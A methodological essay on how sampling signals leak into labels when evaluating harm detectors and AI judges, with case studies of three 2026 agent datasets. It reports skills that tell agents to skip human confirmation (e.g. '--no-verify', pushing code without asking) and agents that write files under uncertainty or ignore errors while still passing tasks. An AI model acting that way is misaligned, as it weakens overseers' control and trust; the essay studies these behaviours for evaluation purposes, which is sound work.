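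Finishing the rubric (the written definition and its examples) before drawing the sample helps keep the sampling signal out of the labels. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied how AI agents with memory lead users to reveal personal details. They developed their definitions on 30 simulated users excluded from the results, and finalized them before anyone opened an item from the main run. The human annotators who checked the AI judges received the same definitions, word for word. A rubric finalized in advance can still contain the signal, so its examples should include a harmless item with the signal and a harmful item without it.

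### What the labeller can see

A labeller who knows an item's stratum has a good reason to use it. Suppose an item contains evidence that is 100 times as common in harmful items as in harmless ones. That evidence raises the probability of harm to about 81% in the high-signal stratum, where 4% of items are harmful, but to only 2% in the low-signal stratum. A labeller who wants to be right as often as possible would therefore call the same item harmful in the first stratum and harmless in the second. A doctor should reason this way when treating a patient, but in an evaluation the resulting labels inflate the score of any detector that relies on the signal.

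Keeping the stratum hidden is mostly clerical work. The program that draws the sample gives each item a random identifier, shuffles the strata together and writes two files. The labelling file contains the identifiers and the content. The key file contains the identifiers, strata, signal values and inclusion probabilities, and labellers can't open it. The evaluator joins the two files only once the labels are final. Each label has a time stamp so that other people can check that nobody revised it after seeing the key. The stratum can still leak through a file name, an old sequential identifier, a highlighted passage or a review queue that starts with the riskiest items.

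For *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous concepts that persist inside safety-trained models, one annotator rated 700 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a word or word fragment drawn from a model. The annotator saw each pair but not the AI judge's score, the measurement from inside the model or the run that produced the pair. The annotator confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms to which the judge had given its highest rating as concrete hazards. Because the annotator couldn't defer to ratings they hadn't seen, the agreement is evidence of the judge's accuracy on these terms.

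Hiding a tool's output from annotators doesn't fully blind them if they know its rules, because they can guess much of the output. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, built a tool that finds poor coding practices in software that uses language models, and tested it on 381 files that people had labelled without seeing its output. They write that no annotator had prior knowledge of the tool, yet they list the paper's two first authors among the annotators.

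A study can also hide too much from its labellers. *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using ‘-Omics’ Technologies* criticises a study of a genetic test that identifies where a cancer started, because the people interpreting the test didn't know the patient's sex or the tumour's pathology, which a clinician would know in practice. The permissions that an AI agent's skill requests may be both the sampling signal and part of what makes the skill malicious. If the definition of malicious refers to permissions, labellers need to see them, but not the stratum's name or the risk score, which exist only because of the sampling.

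Display limits can cause uneven label errors even when the labeller does nothing wrong. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) had people check a classifier that looks for a language model's attempts to use a tool. The first annotator's copies were cut off after 2,400 characters, and one cut removed the evidence. Separately, the stored outputs were limited to 4,000 characters. All ten outputs in the sample that reached this limit came from the largest of the five models, so any lost text would distort only that model's labels. A display limit would likewise distort the labels for a stratum with longer items.

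### Who gets a second look

The signal can also affect labels after the first round if it determines which ones someone reviews. Wang and Sang report this in their own work. They drew 98 outputs, stratified by the classifier's verdict, and showed the annotator only the raw text. The annotator disagreed with the classifier on 13 outputs. They then re-examined only those 13 and reversed ten labels, all in the classifier's favour, which raised its measured precision from 70% to 95%.

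When they noticed that agreement could only go up under this procedure, they started again. A second annotator labelled the same outputs in full, without seeing the classifier's verdicts or the first annotator's labels. They had fixed a rule in advance that a third person would decide every case in which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. This time six of the 15 such cases went against the classifier, and its precision came out at 90%. So most of the original corrections were probably right (the first annotator had often stopped reading before reaching the tool call), but the one-sided review had made the classifier look somewhat better than it was.

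Wang and Sang still don't call the final labels independent of the classifier, because it determined the strata and helped determine which cases went to the third person. If the annotators and the classifier all agree on a wrong label, nobody reviews it, as with the undisputed labels in DeepFact. The review pile should therefore also include a random, unmarked sample of unanimous items.

Independent double labelling uses disagreement between annotators, rather than the signal, to choose cases for review. Kaneko and colleagues had two annotators label each item separately, rotated the pairs between batches, and sent disagreements to a third annotator who had not seen the item before. None of these steps used the AI judge's output. Double labelling will expose careless mistakes, but if both annotators can see the signal, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will then make the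 wrong label look reliable.

### Suggested labels

Evaluators often save time by having a language model suggest a label for a person to confirm or correct. People then tend to choose labels close to the suggestion, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to assign themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or as answers already highlighted.

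The group's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to score GPT-4 itself by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text.

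The change was especially large for one rare theme, people basing their vaccine decision on data. Unaided annotators found four such excerpts, and annotators with suggestions found 19. This is a concern when evaluating rare harm, because a handful of accepted suggestions can make up most of the positives.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without assistance and on 38% when the suggestions were highlighted, so agreement rose as the labels became less independent. With the suggestions, annotators also felt more confident and failed simple comprehension questions no more often. They weren't faster, though part of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

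The themes were subjective and the annotators were crowdworkers, so experts with a sharp definition might be less easily swayed. But people can also accept wrong suggestions on factual tasks. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions for carbon-emission figures taken from tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after marking a suggestion as wrong. Sceptics of AI caught more errors, while performance-based pay had no consistent effect. This suggests that every answer in harm labelling should take the same effort. If "harmful" requires a written justification and "harmless" only a click, labellers have a reason to prefer "harmless".

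A smaller experiment, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), had 18 annotators label 30 videos and found almost no overall change in how varied their labels were. The paper acknowledges that a study of this size can't rule out subtle shifts, and that similar agreement with the consensus doesn't show there was no anchoring.

Machine-written summaries probably carry the same risk. If a conversation is 200 messages long and the reviewer reads a summary of the part that triggered the signal, the reviewer no longer decides independently which parts matter. The safest procedure is for the reviewer to read the item and record a time-stamped label before seeing any suggestion or summary. The reviewer can then see the suggestion and record a second label, but the first should remain in the file.

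### How the mix of items affects labellers

People judge an item partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. An enriched set changes that comparison, and two well-known lines of research reach opposite conclusions about which way this shifts their judgements.

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does little to prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

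The second is about concepts that expand. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people up to 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after 200 dots, and they began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Their judgements changed for dots near the middle of the range but not for clear cases. This happened even when the researchers announced that blue dots would become rarer, told people to stay consistent or offered money for consistency. The same happened with threatening faces and with unethical research proposals, which are closer to what harm labellers judge. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

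The two effects make opposite predictions for an enriched set, where harm is more common than in a random sample.

| Effect | When positives are rare | When positives are more common |
|---|---|---|
| Missed targets (Wolfe) | Labellers miss more positives | Labellers call more items positive |
| Expanding concepts (Levari) | Labellers accept more borderline items as positive | Labellers accept fewer borderline items as positive |

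Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who learned after each answer whether they were right became reluctant to report rare targets, because a run of confirmed "no" answers led them to expect another "no". Without feedback, people sorting items one at a time sometimes widened the category instead, perhaps because so many "no" answers made them doubt their idea of the target.

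Harm labellers rarely get feedback, because no one has the right answers, so a shift in Levari's direction is more likely. Labellers of an enriched set may therefore apply a narrower definition of harm than labellers of a random sample. The shift could well be small. In the studies of road hazards and blood cells that Caruso and colleagues describe, removing feedback ended the reluctance to report rare targets but didn't reliably widen the category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices, and neither group's threshold moved significantly without feedback.

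Most of the range of positive rates that matters here is also below anything these experiments tested. Levari's rarest condition had 6% positives, and the search studies in Caruso's analysis go down to 1%. The relevant comparison is between the equal split of the invented population, which has 2% positives, and a random sample, which has 0.1%.

Labellers do get feedback during training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce misses by placing short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A training round in which half the examples are harmful could affect labellers in the same way when they move on to the real sample. Experience with one batch can carry over to the next, as *How one block of trials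 influences the next* reports for judgements of skin lesions.

Labellers who finish the high-signal stratum before starting the low-signal one go from a batch with 4% positives to one with almost none, which can change their threshold between strata. Shuffling the strata together prevents this. A threshold that is too lax will still cause more errors where borderline items are common, probably in the high-signal stratum, so the rubric should specify how to label common borderline cases.

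Levari's participants couldn't keep their standard fixed when asked to, so it is better to measure drift than to warn annotators against it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an overused phrase in research papers, showed each annotator the items in a different random order and repeated 40 items from early in each batch later on, under new identifiers. Comparing an annotator's first and second labels for those items shows whether their standard has moved.

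### Whether AI judges drift too

An AI judge that labels each item in a separate call has no memory of earlier items, so neither effect can build up over a sequence. The known human causes don't apply either. For instance, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most missed rare targets to lapses in people's attention during a repetitive task (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

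When an AI judge labels many items in one call, the share of harmful items can affect its labels. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) gave language models between 20 and 200 sentences at a time and varied the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Precision and recall for harmful sentences both improved as that share rose. Higher prevalence alone would raise precision, but not recall. The models became more likely to call a sentence harmful when more of the sentences around it were harmful, and they got worse at recognising harmless sentences. This resembles Wolfe's result more than Levari's. An evaluator who sends high-signal items to an AI judge in one batch and low-signal items in another would therefore leak the sampling signal into the labels.

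Even when the judge labels each item in a separate call, the proportion of harmful items in the sample can influence its labels through the prompt. The prompt may say that harm is common or contain mostly harmful examples. A developer may also adjust the wording until the judge does well on a development set in which half the items are harmful, leaving it with a threshold suited to that proportion. These influences apply to every item regardless of stratum, unlike the effect of labelling each stratum in a separate batch.

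### One model for both jobs

When the same model supplies both the risk score and the gold label, the result is a form of incorporation bias. Suppose the model misclassifies violent fiction as real threats. The sampling program selects the stories because of their high scores, and the model then labels them harmful. The model will also rarely label low-signal items harmful, because it has already scored them as harmless. Its false positives therefore end up in the high-signal stratum and its missed positives in the low-signal stratum.

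Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Schroeder and colleagues also tested Llama, a model from another company, which scored 0.44 against the unaided human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models evidently interpreted the themes in similar ways that people didn't share.

Kaneko and colleagues found less cause for concern in a different task. They had two models from different companies label how users reacted to an agent's remarks. The models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a separate sample, a model agreed with the final human labels at 0.71. If the models had shared many errors that people didn't make, they would probably have agreed more with each other than with people.

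Human checks of an AI labeller should therefore report results separately for each stratum. Kaneko and colleagues checked 100 positive and 100 negative decisions from each of their AI judges, and found that one judge matched the human labels in 92% of cases and the other in 88%. This is a sound way to check both kinds of decision, but a pooled figure of 92% could combine 99% agreement in one stratum with 85% in the other, and an evaluator worried about leakage needs to see that gap.

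Evaluators can also check for leakage by planting items whose true status they already know. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a search for wrong labels in image benchmarks, used such controls to measure its annotator's error rates and correct the results. It had only 14 usable controls with wrong labels and acknowledges that this limits its estimates. One mistake on 14 controls would be consistent with a true error rate from under 1% to about 34%. To detect leakage, an evaluator would need enough controls in each stratum to tell the strata's error rates apart.

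### When the signal is visible in the item

Blinding works best when the sampling signal is outside the content, such as a risk score or the group where the item was posted. If the signal is a keyword, labellers will see it in the text even when the stratum is hidden, and an experienced labeller may soon work out the selection rule.

The sampling feature is often legitimate evidence. A message containing the word "kill" is more likely to be a threat than one without it, and a labeller has to consider the word to understand the message. The signal leaks into the label when the labeller gives the feature more weight than the definition supports, for example by treating "this traffic is killing me" as borderline, or by reading a threat less carefully because it contains no violent words.

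Masking the keyword would stop this but often make the item impossible to judge. A better approach is to make labellers give reasons that don't depend on the word alone. The rubric can divide the definition into questions, such as whether the message has a real target and whether the writer expresses an intention to act. The labeller answers each question and marks the supporting passage. A positive label supported only by the keyword then stands out, and a second person can review it. The second person should also review a random share of the other labels, for the reason Wang and Sang discovered.

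The evaluator can also choose a less visible signal. A classifier score that draws on many features is harder to recognise in the text than a short keyword list. Combining several signals also helps, because no single feature then marks the high-signal stratum. Either way, high-signal negatives are still harder to label than other negatives, because some of the same features that set off the signal also make them look harmful to people.

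### A relabelling test

An evaluator can measure leakage by having people label the same items under different conditions, even without knowing any item's true status. That status is the same in every condition, so a systematic difference in the labels must come from what the labellers saw.

The test takes a random subset from each stratum and produces three versions of each item, one with no stratum tag, one with the correct tag and one with a false tag. Different labellers receive the versions at random, so nobody judges the same item twice. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had the equivalent of the untagged and correctly tagged versions. The falsely tagged version is needed because a correct tag can also help labellers find real positives. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that a positive index test may lead people to search more carefully for disease. Extra positives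 under a correct tag could therefore be real ones that other labellers missed.

Here is an invented result for 200 items from each stratum, with the number of positive labels in each condition:

| Items | Stratum hidden | Correct stratum shown | Wrong stratum shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 high-signal | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 200 low-signal | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Labellers marked 23 of the 400 items positive (16 + 7) when they were tagged "high-signal", but only nine (1 + 8) when the same items were tagged "low-signal". The "high-signal" tag therefore raised the share of positive labels by 3.5 percentage points. The seven positives among low-signal items falsely tagged "high-signal" are especially strong evidence of the tag's influence, because the 200 low-signal items should contain almost no real harm.

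To check whether chance could explain the difference, the evaluator can use the exact McNemar test, as Wang and Sang did for their paired comparisons. The evaluator counts the items whose label changed in each direction. Suppose 15 were positive only with the "high-signal" tag and one only with the "low-signal" tag. If the tag had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests.

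The test needs at least six changed labels, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% significance level. If a tag changes 1% of labels, getting six changes takes about 600 items on average. Even if none of 600 labels changed, the tag could still be affecting up to about 0.5% of items. In the high-signal stratum of the invented population, that rate could produce 96 false positives alongside 800 real positives. Adding borderline items makes the test more sensitive, but the evaluator must then weight the results before applying them to the whole sample.

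Labels given under a false tag should never enter the gold set, and the labellers should learn afterwards that some tags were wrong. The test is easier with an AI judge, because the evaluator can run all three versions of every item in separate calls. Repeating the version with the tag hidden shows how often the judge changes its answer when its input is the same.

Tags can't be used to test for a signal that is visible in the item. If the signal is a keyword, the evaluator can instead compare labels on the original text with labels on a copy edited to remove the keyword but keep the meaning. If the meaning is unchanged and labellers mark fewer of the copies as harmful, they were responding to the word. The edits need checking. Kaneko and colleagues used a language model to remove particular remarks from an agent's replies, and people judged that 88% of 60 edits had removed everything intended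 without changing anything else. The evaluator would have to discard faulty edits before comparing labels, preferably with someone who hasn't seen the labels judging which edits are faulty.

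## Three AI agent datasets compared

Three datasets from 2026 use a warning sign to organise the labelling of AI agents' skills or behaviour. Their papers all state that the sign is not the label, but the datasets differ in how much of the sign the labellers could see.

*From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a structured summary of an agent skill helps an AI judge to spot risks. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) measured how often skills tell an agent to act with less human oversight, for example by pushing code without confirmation. Its units were single sentences, bullet points, table cells or lines of code. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for unreliable behaviour in records of agents at work, including runs in which the agent completed its task.

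| | Liang and colleagues | Sanko and Tian | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items | 252 of 6,184 skills | 1,600 of 370,285 units | All 31,264 runs |
| Signal | Tool calls, network or credential access, branching, loops | Type of oversight phrase | Score based on writes, errors and uncertainty |
| Labellers | Three AI models | One author, plus an AI second coder for 1,000 units | One AI model, with two people checking 300 runs |
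| What labellers saw of the signal | The full record it comes from | The phrase itself | The risk level and suggested starting points |

### What the signals were

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, is mostly instructions in ordinary prose. Liang and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to convert each file into a record with fixed fields. They call the format SSL, for its scheduling, structural and logical layers. These cover what the skill is for, the phases of its work, and its individual actions with the resources they touch.

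The sampling signal comes from the same records. Skills with both tool calls and network or credential resources went into a high-signal stratum, skills with branching or loops into a medium one, and the rest into a low one. The paper doesn't give the size of each stratum or the number of skills drawn from it. Anyone with all 6,184 records could reconstruct both by applying the rule, then compute sampling weights if the selection within each stratum was random.

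Each of the 252 skills has a yes-or-no label for each of six risks. The share of positives ranges from 6% for privilege escalation (15 skills) to 49% for data exfiltration (123 skills). Without weights, these figures describe only the enriched set.

Some label definitions overlap with the sampling signal. "Credential access" includes reading passwords or keys, and "resource abuse" includes runaway loops. Even a harmless password manager can be a correct positive, because the label records a risk visible in the text, whether or not anyone intends harm.

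Sanko and Tian searched 1.53 million skills with 36 text patterns for phrases about oversight, such as "without asking" and the flag "--no-verify". They found 817,479 distinct units. The patterns fall into eight categories, and each unit's stratum is the rarest category it matches. The smallest stratum has 5,266 units, so a simple random sample of 1,600 would include only about ten of them. They therefore drew about 200 units from each stratum. Before sampling, they kept at most two units per code repository in each stratum, which left 370,285.

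Every unit in this sample contains an oversight phrase, but the phrase doesn't determine the label. "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it in a list headed "Never". Keyword matching has a precision of only 0.20 on the study's test set, so a detector gains little by relying on these phrases. Units without such a phrase could not be selected, so the results don't cover them.

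One rule in the written definitions brings the sampling signal close to the label. If a skill tells the agent to run a command with a flag that suppresses confirmation prompts, the command counts as loosening oversight. Permission flags account for 33.9% of the loosening directives. Excluding them would lower the share of units that loosen oversight from 13.3% to about 8.8%, so readers who regard such flags as ordinary engineering will want the lower figure.

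The runs in OpenClawBench come from six language models doing tasks from BFCL, a public test of how well models use tools. An automatic check (the "oracle") records whether each run passed. A formula then scores each run's risk by adding points, including 2.2 for each write to an external file or service, 1.6 for each step with signs of an error and 3.0 for each write made under uncertainty. Scores below 35 are low risk and scores of 65 or more are high risk.

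This signal guided the labelling itself, so it could leak into the labels even without oversampling. It had no effect on which runs were labelled, because all of them were. The target behaviour also resembles the signal. The five types of anomaly include writing before resolving an ambiguity, writing to an external file too early and ignoring an error.

### What the labellers saw

For the skills benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each read the complete SKILL.md file and the complete SSL record, and a majority vote decided each label. The SSL record contains the fields that determine a skill's stratum, so hiding the stratum's name would not have hidden the sampling signal. The models disagreed on 402 of the 1,512 labels (252 skills times six risks). They voted again on those labels using both documents and the first-round labels and reasons, so no round of labelling used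 the source file alone.

Sanko and Tian were stricter with their AI coder, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it only the written definitions and each unit with its section heading and neighbouring units. Before comparing its labels with the human ones, they stored a time-stamped hash of its labels, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a label afterwards. They left this model out of their comparison of detectors because it had helped produce the labels and would have had an unfair advantage.

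The first author labelled or reviewed every unit and settled every disagreement with the AI coder, but the paper does not say whether this author was blind to stratum for these main labels. It does say so for a separate check of 319 units, which estimated how many directives the search patterns miss.

Blinding could not have hidden the phrase itself, which the AI coder also saw. The two coders agreed well on the 400-unit test set, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the choice between loosening, tightening and neither. However, a phrase could have misled both coders in the same way.

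For another 500 of the 1,600 units, an AI model suggested labels and the author reviewed them, changing 8.4%. Sanko and Tian acknowledge that suggestions can anchor a reviewer and don't count this review as agreement. Their separate estimates of the share of loosening units from each labelled set ranged from 12.5% to 15.6%, so the suggested labels probably didn't shift the overall figure much.

In OpenClawBench, the labelling model received the sampling signal directly, because its input included each run's risk level, the oracle's verdict and a slice name such as "pass_high_risk". Liu and colleagues call the slices "annotation priors", and their table describes the high-risk ones as "anomaly-prior-positive context" and low-risk passing runs as "normal/control-heavy context". If the model relies on these priors, the signal leaks into the labels.

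The labelling had four stages. The first selected runs for closer analysis, based partly on the risk slice. The second chose the type of anomaly, the third recorded where it began and how serious it was, and the fourth checked the result for consistency. If the model missed an anomaly in a low-risk run at the first stage, that run might never have been analysed closely.

The risk signals also supplied candidates for the step where an anomaly begins, such as the first external write, the first error and the steps with the highest risk scores. The model received these candidates in its input and could move or reject them, and its instructions asked for the earliest point at which the process becomes unreliable. But if an agent makes an unfounded assumption at step 2 and writes a file based on it at step 5, the list would point to step 5, and a model that accepted this candidate would miss that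 the anomaly began at step 2.

### Does the SSL record improve the judge?

Liang and colleagues gave a fixed AI judge, again DeepSeek-V3.2, different descriptions of the same 252 skills and compared its answers with the gold labels. The scores are macro averages over the six risks.

| What the judge saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.823 | 0.148 | 0.235 |
| SKILL.md | 0.828 | 0.283 | 0.409 |
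| SSL record | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.422 |
| SKILL.md and SSL record | 0.884 | 0.382 | 0.509 |

The judge did best when it read the same two documents that the labelling models had read. The record may help the judge find real risks, but it may also have influenced the labels and the judge in the same direction.

An invented example shows how large the second effect could be. For a single risk, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positives missed. Suppose 100 skills are truly positive and the judge finds 30 of them, with or without the record. Because of the record, both the labelling models and the judge also mark ten harmless skills as risky.

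The gold labels now contain 110 positives. Against these labels, the judge with the record appears to find 40 positives and scores 80/150, or 0.53, while the judge without it finds 30 and scores 60/140, or 0.43. Against the true labels, the judge with the record has ten false alarms and scores 0.43, while the judge without it scores 60/130, or 0.46. The ten wrong labels turn a loss of 0.03 into a gain of 0.10, about the size of the gain in the study.

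The records contain errors of this kind. People checked selected claims from 100 records against the source files and found support for 83% of the claims. The labelling models received the records with the other 17% uncorrected.

The labels probably don't just copy the record. The labelling rules required evidence in the original file for every positive. The researchers also audited a sample of final labels, and a positive passed only if the auditor could find the evidence in the source, but the paper reports neither the size of the audit nor its result. The auditors also saw the models' reasons, which could have directed them to the same passages.

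The rule about evidence works best against invented facts and less well when the evidence is real but its importance is in question. One skill in the study manages Gmail and can send, forward and watch messages. From the source alone, the judge flagged only data exfiltration. With the record, it also flagged destructive behaviour and resource abuse, and then matched all six gold labels. The operations are in the source file, but whether they amount to "resource abuse" is a matter of judgement, and the labelling models saw the same list of operations when they made that judgement.

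A second case, a skill that handles login tokens, shows the opposite pattern. Its source file discusses secrets at length, while the record emphasises checking and building requests. The judge correctly flagged data exfiltration and credential access from the source alone, but missed both when it also had the record. Here the labelling models evidently relied on the source despite having the record. Liang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either pattern occurs.

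The score of 0.422 for the record alone is also some evidence that the labels were not mostly copied from the record. If they had been, a judge given only the record should have scored much higher than one given only the source, which scored 0.409. But this judge flagged few cases whichever documents it was given, and it missed more than 60% of the positives even with both. Its low score on the record alone could therefore reflect how rarely it flags anything. The result makes crude copying unlikely but does not rule out the ten-label effect in the example.

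The results for individual risks don't show whether leakage explains the gain. Adding the record to the source raised F1 most for data exfiltration (by 0.19), resource abuse (0.15) and credential access (0.09), the risks most closely related to the network, loop and credential fields. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a record that really makes such operations easier to find.

Liang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 252 skills and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.152 for the gain. This makes it unlikely that the gain is an accident of which skills they drew, but the interval doesn't account for labelling errors, because every resample uses the same labels.

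Relabelling the 252 skills without the SSL record would settle most of the question. The same three models could do this from the source alone, with the same instructions, in 756 calls plus any needed to resolve disagreements. The judge's existing answers could then be scored against the new labels. If the gain stayed near 0.10, the record's influence on the labels could not be its main cause. The published gain would mostly reflect the shared record if it disappeared under the new labels.

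The new labels could also be flawed, because a model reading only a long file may miss real risks that the record would have helped it find. People should closely read the source of the skills on which the two sets of labels differ, plus a random sample of the others. Liang and colleagues took a similar precaution in a separate test of searching for skills, where the model rating the realism of each search query was given only the query and the raw SKILL.md file.

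Liu and colleagues did such a rescoring with a detector trained on labels from an AI model. Against labels of the same kind, the detector beat GPT-5.4 by 0.30 in F1. Against human labels for 300 runs, the same predictions gave 0.58 for the detector and 0.29 for GPT-5.4, so the AI labels had not created the lead. Most of the lead disappeared when GPT-5.4 received the full written definitions, which raised its score to 0.56.

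### Prevalence and detector scores in the oversight study

Sanko and Tian corrected for unequal sampling by weighting each stratum by its size among the 370,285 distinct units that contain an oversight phrase. They estimate that 13.3% of these units loosen oversight (95% interval 11.7% to 15.0%) and 36.4% tighten it. For whole skills, they relied instead on a detector, which found at least one loosening directive in 5.8% of them.

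They tested this detector on 400 gold units, 61 of which loosen oversight, and it had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.70. The paper mentions no weights for these scores, and the numbers are consistent with unweighted counts. Finding 37 of the 61 positives gives a recall of 0.61, and the Wilson confidence interval for that proportion runs from 0.48 to 0.72, as reported. The other methods' recalls also correspond to whole numbers out of 61, such as 28 for the best single scanner, which would rarely happen with weighted estimates.

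The scores therefore come from a sample in which rare types of phrase count about as much as common ones, and the detector could do better or worse on the real mixture. The published figures allow a rough check. The gold set has 61 positive units and the detector flagged about 53 units, or 0.87 flags per positive. If that ratio held everywhere and the true share of positives were 13.3%, the detector would have flagged 11.6% of all units, but it flagged 10.3%.

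The difference could mean that the detector misses more directives in the large strata than the gold set suggests. But it could also be due to chance. If the true share were 11.7%, the lower end of the interval, the same ratio would predict 10.2%. Reporting recall and precision by stratum would help distinguish these explanations, although 61 positives spread over eight strata leave few in each.

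The detector's result also calls for caution because the researchers chose to combine its two classifiers after seeing how each performed on the gold set, which they say may make the result look slightly better than it is. This doesn't affect the 13.3%, which rests on human labels. The remaining doubt about that figure is whether the author's knowledge of the phrases influenced any labels. A second person who had never seen the lexicon could test this by relabelling a few hundred units.

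### What the high-risk runs show

In OpenClawBench, 31,135 runs passed their task, and the labelling model marked 2,904 of them (9.3%) as anomalous. Liu and colleagues highlight the 1,904 passing runs with a high risk score, of which 1,765 (92.7%) were labelled anomalous. By subtraction, 1,139 of the other 29,231 passing runs (3.9%) were labelled anomalous. High-risk runs were thus about 24 times as likely as the others to receive that label.

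Part of this gap must be real, because the score counts events that often accompany the anomalies. Part may come from the overlap between the score and the definitions, and part from a labelling model that had access to the risk level. The percentages alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

The paper's appendices suggest that the gap depends heavily on how the labels were made. For the released data, Liu and colleagues had the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the runs again with a single prompt, and kept only high-confidence labels. They describe the prompt as self-contained but don't say whether it included the risk level.

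They also assembled a separate pool of 300 passing runs, 100 from each risk level, to test how sensitive the score is to its weights. At the original rate, about 93 of the 100 high-risk runs should be anomalous, but the paper reports only 55 anomalies among the 233 labelled runs in the whole pool. These labels are probably from the second round, since the first covered the entire corpus. If so, at least 38 of the expected 93 anomalies were relabelled as normal or lost their label.

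The risk score's AUC against these 233 labels was 0.756, whereas rates of 92.7% and 3.9% would imply an AUC above 0.9 in a pool like this. The comparison is rough because 67 runs have no label, and many of those could be high-risk anomalies. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that the 92.7% rate would hold in other sets of high-risk runs.

The human check in OpenClawBench, Gold-300, covers 300 runs from the test set, 50 from each of the six models. Two of the researchers labelled every run without seeing the AI's labels or each other's. They settled on 25 anomalous runs and 275 normal ones. The AI's second-round labels matched theirs on 280 runs (93.3%).

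The AI labels matched the human labels on 280 of the 300 runs, but calling every run normal would have matched on 275. The AI labels were still informative, since they included all 25 anomalies and their Cohen's kappa with the human labels works out at 0.68, compared with 0.62 between the two human annotators. But the AI also marked 20 normal runs as anomalous, so people rejected 44% of its 45 positives.

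Gold-300 supports the paper's broader finding that agents can complete tasks while behaving unreliably. The two people judged 8.3% of the runs anomalous, close to the original 9.3%, and almost all runs in the corpus passed their task. The finding does not appear to depend on what the labelling model knew about risk.

It can't show whether the risk level leaked into the labels behind the 92.7%, because it checks the second round, not the first. It is also balanced by model instead of by risk, so only about 18 of its runs are likely to be high-risk. None of its 25 anomalies is a premature external write or an ignored error, two of the types closest to the risk signals. The paper doesn't state whether the two people saw the risk levels. The released files omit those levels, so outsiders can't check whether the 20 false alarms cluster in high-risk runs.

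The risk-balanced pool allows a better test. One annotator has labelled 110 of its runs by hand. If the annotator did not see the risk level, Liu and colleagues could compare those labels with the first-round labels at each level. A much higher rate of false alarms among the high-risk runs would be evidence of leakage, although labellers who can't see the risk level might also find those runs harder to judge. Having the AI relabel the same runs without seeing the risk level would distinguish the two explanations.

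## What oversampling does to measured discrimination

Even with perfect gold labels, a detector's score on an enriched set can differ from its performance in the population, because the score also depends on the mix of items. Some metrics are much more sensitive to the mix than others.

### Sampling by true status alone

In the simplest enriched set, an item's chance of selection depends only on whether it is positive. Suppose an evaluator could draw 500 positives and 500 negatives at random from the invented population to test detector A, which catches 80% of all positives and flags 1.4% of all negatives. The expected recall and false positive rate are still 80% and 1.4%, since neither depends on the proportions of positives and negatives. The expected AUC is unchanged for the same reason.

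Precision and F1 do change. In the population, detector A flags 800 positives and 13,638 negatives, so its precision is 5.5% and its F1 is 0.10. In the balanced sample, it flags about 400 positives and seven negatives, so its precision is 98% and its F1 is 0.88. An evaluator can recover the true precision from recall and the false positive rate only if they know the prevalence. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* makes this point about medical studies that take patients and healthy controls from a source population of unknown size. Doctors can't use such studies to work out how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease.

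Using F1 on a balanced sample can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers detector A's recall to 50% and its false positive rate to 0.1%. On the balanced sample its F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.67, so the evaluator would keep the lenient threshold. In the population, the stricter threshold raises F1 from 0.10 to 0.40.

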